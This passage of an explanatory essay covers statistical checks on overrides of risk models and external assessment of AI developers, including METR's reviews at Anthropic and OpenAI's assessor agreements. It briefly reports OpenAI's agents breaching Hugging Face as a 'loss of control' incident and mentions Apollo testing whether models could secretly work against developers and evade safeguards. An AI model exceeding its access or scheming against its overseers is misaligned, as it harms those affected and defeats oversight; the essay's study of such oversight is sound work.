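Many banks investigate when overrides exceed a set limit, and Tasche proposes deriving that limit from the model's accuracy. Nobody can identify every wrong rating, so he merges all the grades into two, "safe" and "risky". A grade counts as risky if it is more common among borrowers who later default than among those who don't. The model's **natural error rate** is the share of borrowers who default despite a safe grade or don't default despite a risky one. Under his proposal, the override rate shouldn't exceed this error rate.

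The calculation is simple if the scores of defaulters and other borrowers form two bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUC is then Φ(d/√2), and the natural error rate is Φ(−d/2) when the dividing line is halfway between the centres. An AUC of 0.9 means d is about 1.81, so the limit is about 18%.

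| AUC | Limit on the override rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 32% |
| 0.85 | 23% |
| 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 12% |

Real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves. Tasche also tried a less regular example with 17 grades. At an AUC of 0.9, the limit in that example was 20% if 1% of borrowers defaulted and 15% if 10% did. The method also assumes that the model estimates the overall level of risk correctly and that experts correct only fundamental errors, where a safe borrower looks risky or a risky one looks safe.

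The limit is very generous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default and the AUC is 0.9. The model puts about nine future defaulters on the safe side and 173 sound borrowers on the risky side, so 182 borrowers are counted as errors. But about 19% of the borrowers on the risky side will default, compared with 5% overall, so the bank is right to worry about those 173. Tasche accepts that experts can't identify most of the misclassified borrowers, so he treats the figure as a maximum, not a target.

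Poor overrides can easily stay within a limit on the override rate. The Ontario probation tool had an AUC of about 0.74, which gives a limit of about 32%. Officers overrode only 15.4% of risk bands and still made the predictions worse.

### Comparing the rate with its usual level

An organisation can also watch for changes in its own override rate. Suppose it makes 400 decisions a year and expects to override 5% of them. The average number of overrides is then 20, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. A common rule is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means more than 33 overrides or fewer than seven. If the underlying rate hasn't changed, a count above 33 will occur only about once in 500 years. A count below seven could mean that reviewers have begun to approve every result automatically.

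This control limit detects only large changes. If the true rate rose from 5% to 8%, the organisation would miss it in about six years out of ten. The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, so one new instruction that affects 30 similar cases could trigger the alarm. The limit can't show whether the usual rate was acceptable, so an organisation that had always overridden far too many results would get no alarm until its rate rose further.

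### When the score influences the reviewers

A low override rate doesn't show that a test is good if the score affects how reviewers work. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a way to monitor experts who use AI advice in fields such as medicine and lending. A language model scores each piece of advice on whether it follows the institution's policy and whether evidence supports it, and the system records whether the expert overrides the advice. In one invented example, an AI recommends rejecting a mortgage application because of a short employment history. The advice gets a low score for evidence, so the monitoring system flags it for review and the expert overrides it.

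This may be a good way to direct experts' attention, but it makes overrides useless as evidence that the scores are accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, and the system flags 200 at random. Experts catch 80% of the mistakes in the flagged advice, which they read carefully, and 20% of those in the rest.

| | Pieces of advice | Wrong | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
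| Flagged | 200 | 20 | 16 | 8% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 80 | 16 | 2% |

Experts override flagged advice four times as often as unflagged advice, although the flags contain no information. Tempest-Walters plans to compare the scores with later outcomes, which avoids this problem. So far the framework has had only a small trial, in which the language model gave the same scores on two runs. This is evidence that the scores are consistent, but it doesn't show whether they are accurate.

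Reviewers who see a score may also defer to it, which makes a poor test look better than it is. Both effects are likely at AI developers. Google DeepMind looks more closely at models that cross an alert threshold, and its experts know which ones did. If they rarely find danger in models below the threshold, the test may be missing few dangerous models, or the experts may not have looked closely. A company could find out which by giving a random selection of unflagged models the same full review, with the scores hidden from the reviewers.

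### Too few cases

Control limits work badly when there are as few decisions as AI developers make. With 36 determinations a year, the earlier estimate for monthly releases, and an expected override rate of 5%, the limit would be reached at six overrides. If the true rate tripled to 15%, the company would miss the change in more than half of years.

Outcomes are no easier to interpret. Suppose a company clears 12 flagged models and all 12 prove harmless. Reviewers who were wrong 22% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting all 12 right, so the 95% upper bound on their error rate is 22%. To bring the upper bound below 9%, the limit for clearing a model in the earlier example, the company would have to clear 32 models without a mistake. At three clearances a year, this would take more than ten years. The models, the tests and probably most of the reviewers would have changed by then.

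Companies therefore need other evidence about their reviewers, such as whether a committee reaches the same decision when it is given an old case again without being told that the case is old. If the committee reverses itself on four of 20 files, its decisions are noisy, although with so few files the true rate of reversal could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Companies can also use fictional files, like those proposed for training committee members, to test whether launch pressure affects decisions. A company could give some reviewers a file that mentions a launch next week and others the same file with no date, then compare how often each group clears the model. Reviewers who realise that a case isn't real may be more careful than usual, so the company should mix these files in with real ones.

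Repeating decisions can reveal that a committee is inconsistent, but not that it is consistently too lenient. Checking for leniency requires data on outcomes, and reviewers can forecast some outcomes that will be known soon. Before a release, they might write down the chance that an outside tester will get the model to complete a simulated attack within 90 days, or that users will find a way around a particular safeguard. Ten such forecasts for each of 36 determinations a year would produce 360 forecasts. Forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together, so these would provide less information than 360 independent ones, but still far more than waiting for a disaster. The company should record them before anyone knows the outcomes, because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they expected what happened.

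Near misses are also more common than disasters. A useful near-miss report might describe a dangerous request that only the last safeguard stopped, or a model that the committee nearly cleared before someone found a mistake in the test. Public incident databases can't replace these reports. Tempest-Walters notes that they rely on news coverage and voluntary submissions, and so contain only events that somebody noticed.

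However, the number of reported near misses can rise even as a company becomes safer. If 50 near misses occur and staff report 20% of them, the company counts ten. If 30 occur the next year and staff report 60%, it counts 18. Companies may also discourage internal reports if they expect them to be quoted in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

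### Outside assessors

All of these checks can fail if the company runs them on itself. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio,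 need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz describes the terms in his newsletter, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
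| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks; can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

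Critics object that this is much less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

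The restriction on which staff assessors can speak to matters even if OpenAI is not trying to hide anything. Suppose five of 100 employees know about a problem and the company lets assessors speak to 20. If it picked the 20 at random, there would be about a one in three chance that none of them knew. A company that wanted to hide the problem could pick 20 employees who didn't know about it.

Time is another limit. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

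None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as Mowshowitz points out, and this is the biggest gap for anyone interested in overrides. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closest to checking this, because it would cover how test results inform decisions to release models. Even a small sample could be useful to an outside assessor. If four of a year's 36 determinations were badly wrong, an assessor who picked 12 at random would have an 82% chance of including at least one of the four. However, the assessor has to choose the 12 and needs enough access to recognise a bad decision.

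METR has done this kind of check on individual determinations at Anthropic, in work separate from the embedded team. It reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from models automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Without METR's review, outsiders would have had trouble judging how much the determination depended on so few employees.

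The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), disagreed more directly with Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

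KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration of its AI R&D, but readers can't fully check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL also reports that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

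Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The concern is legitimate, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on its word.
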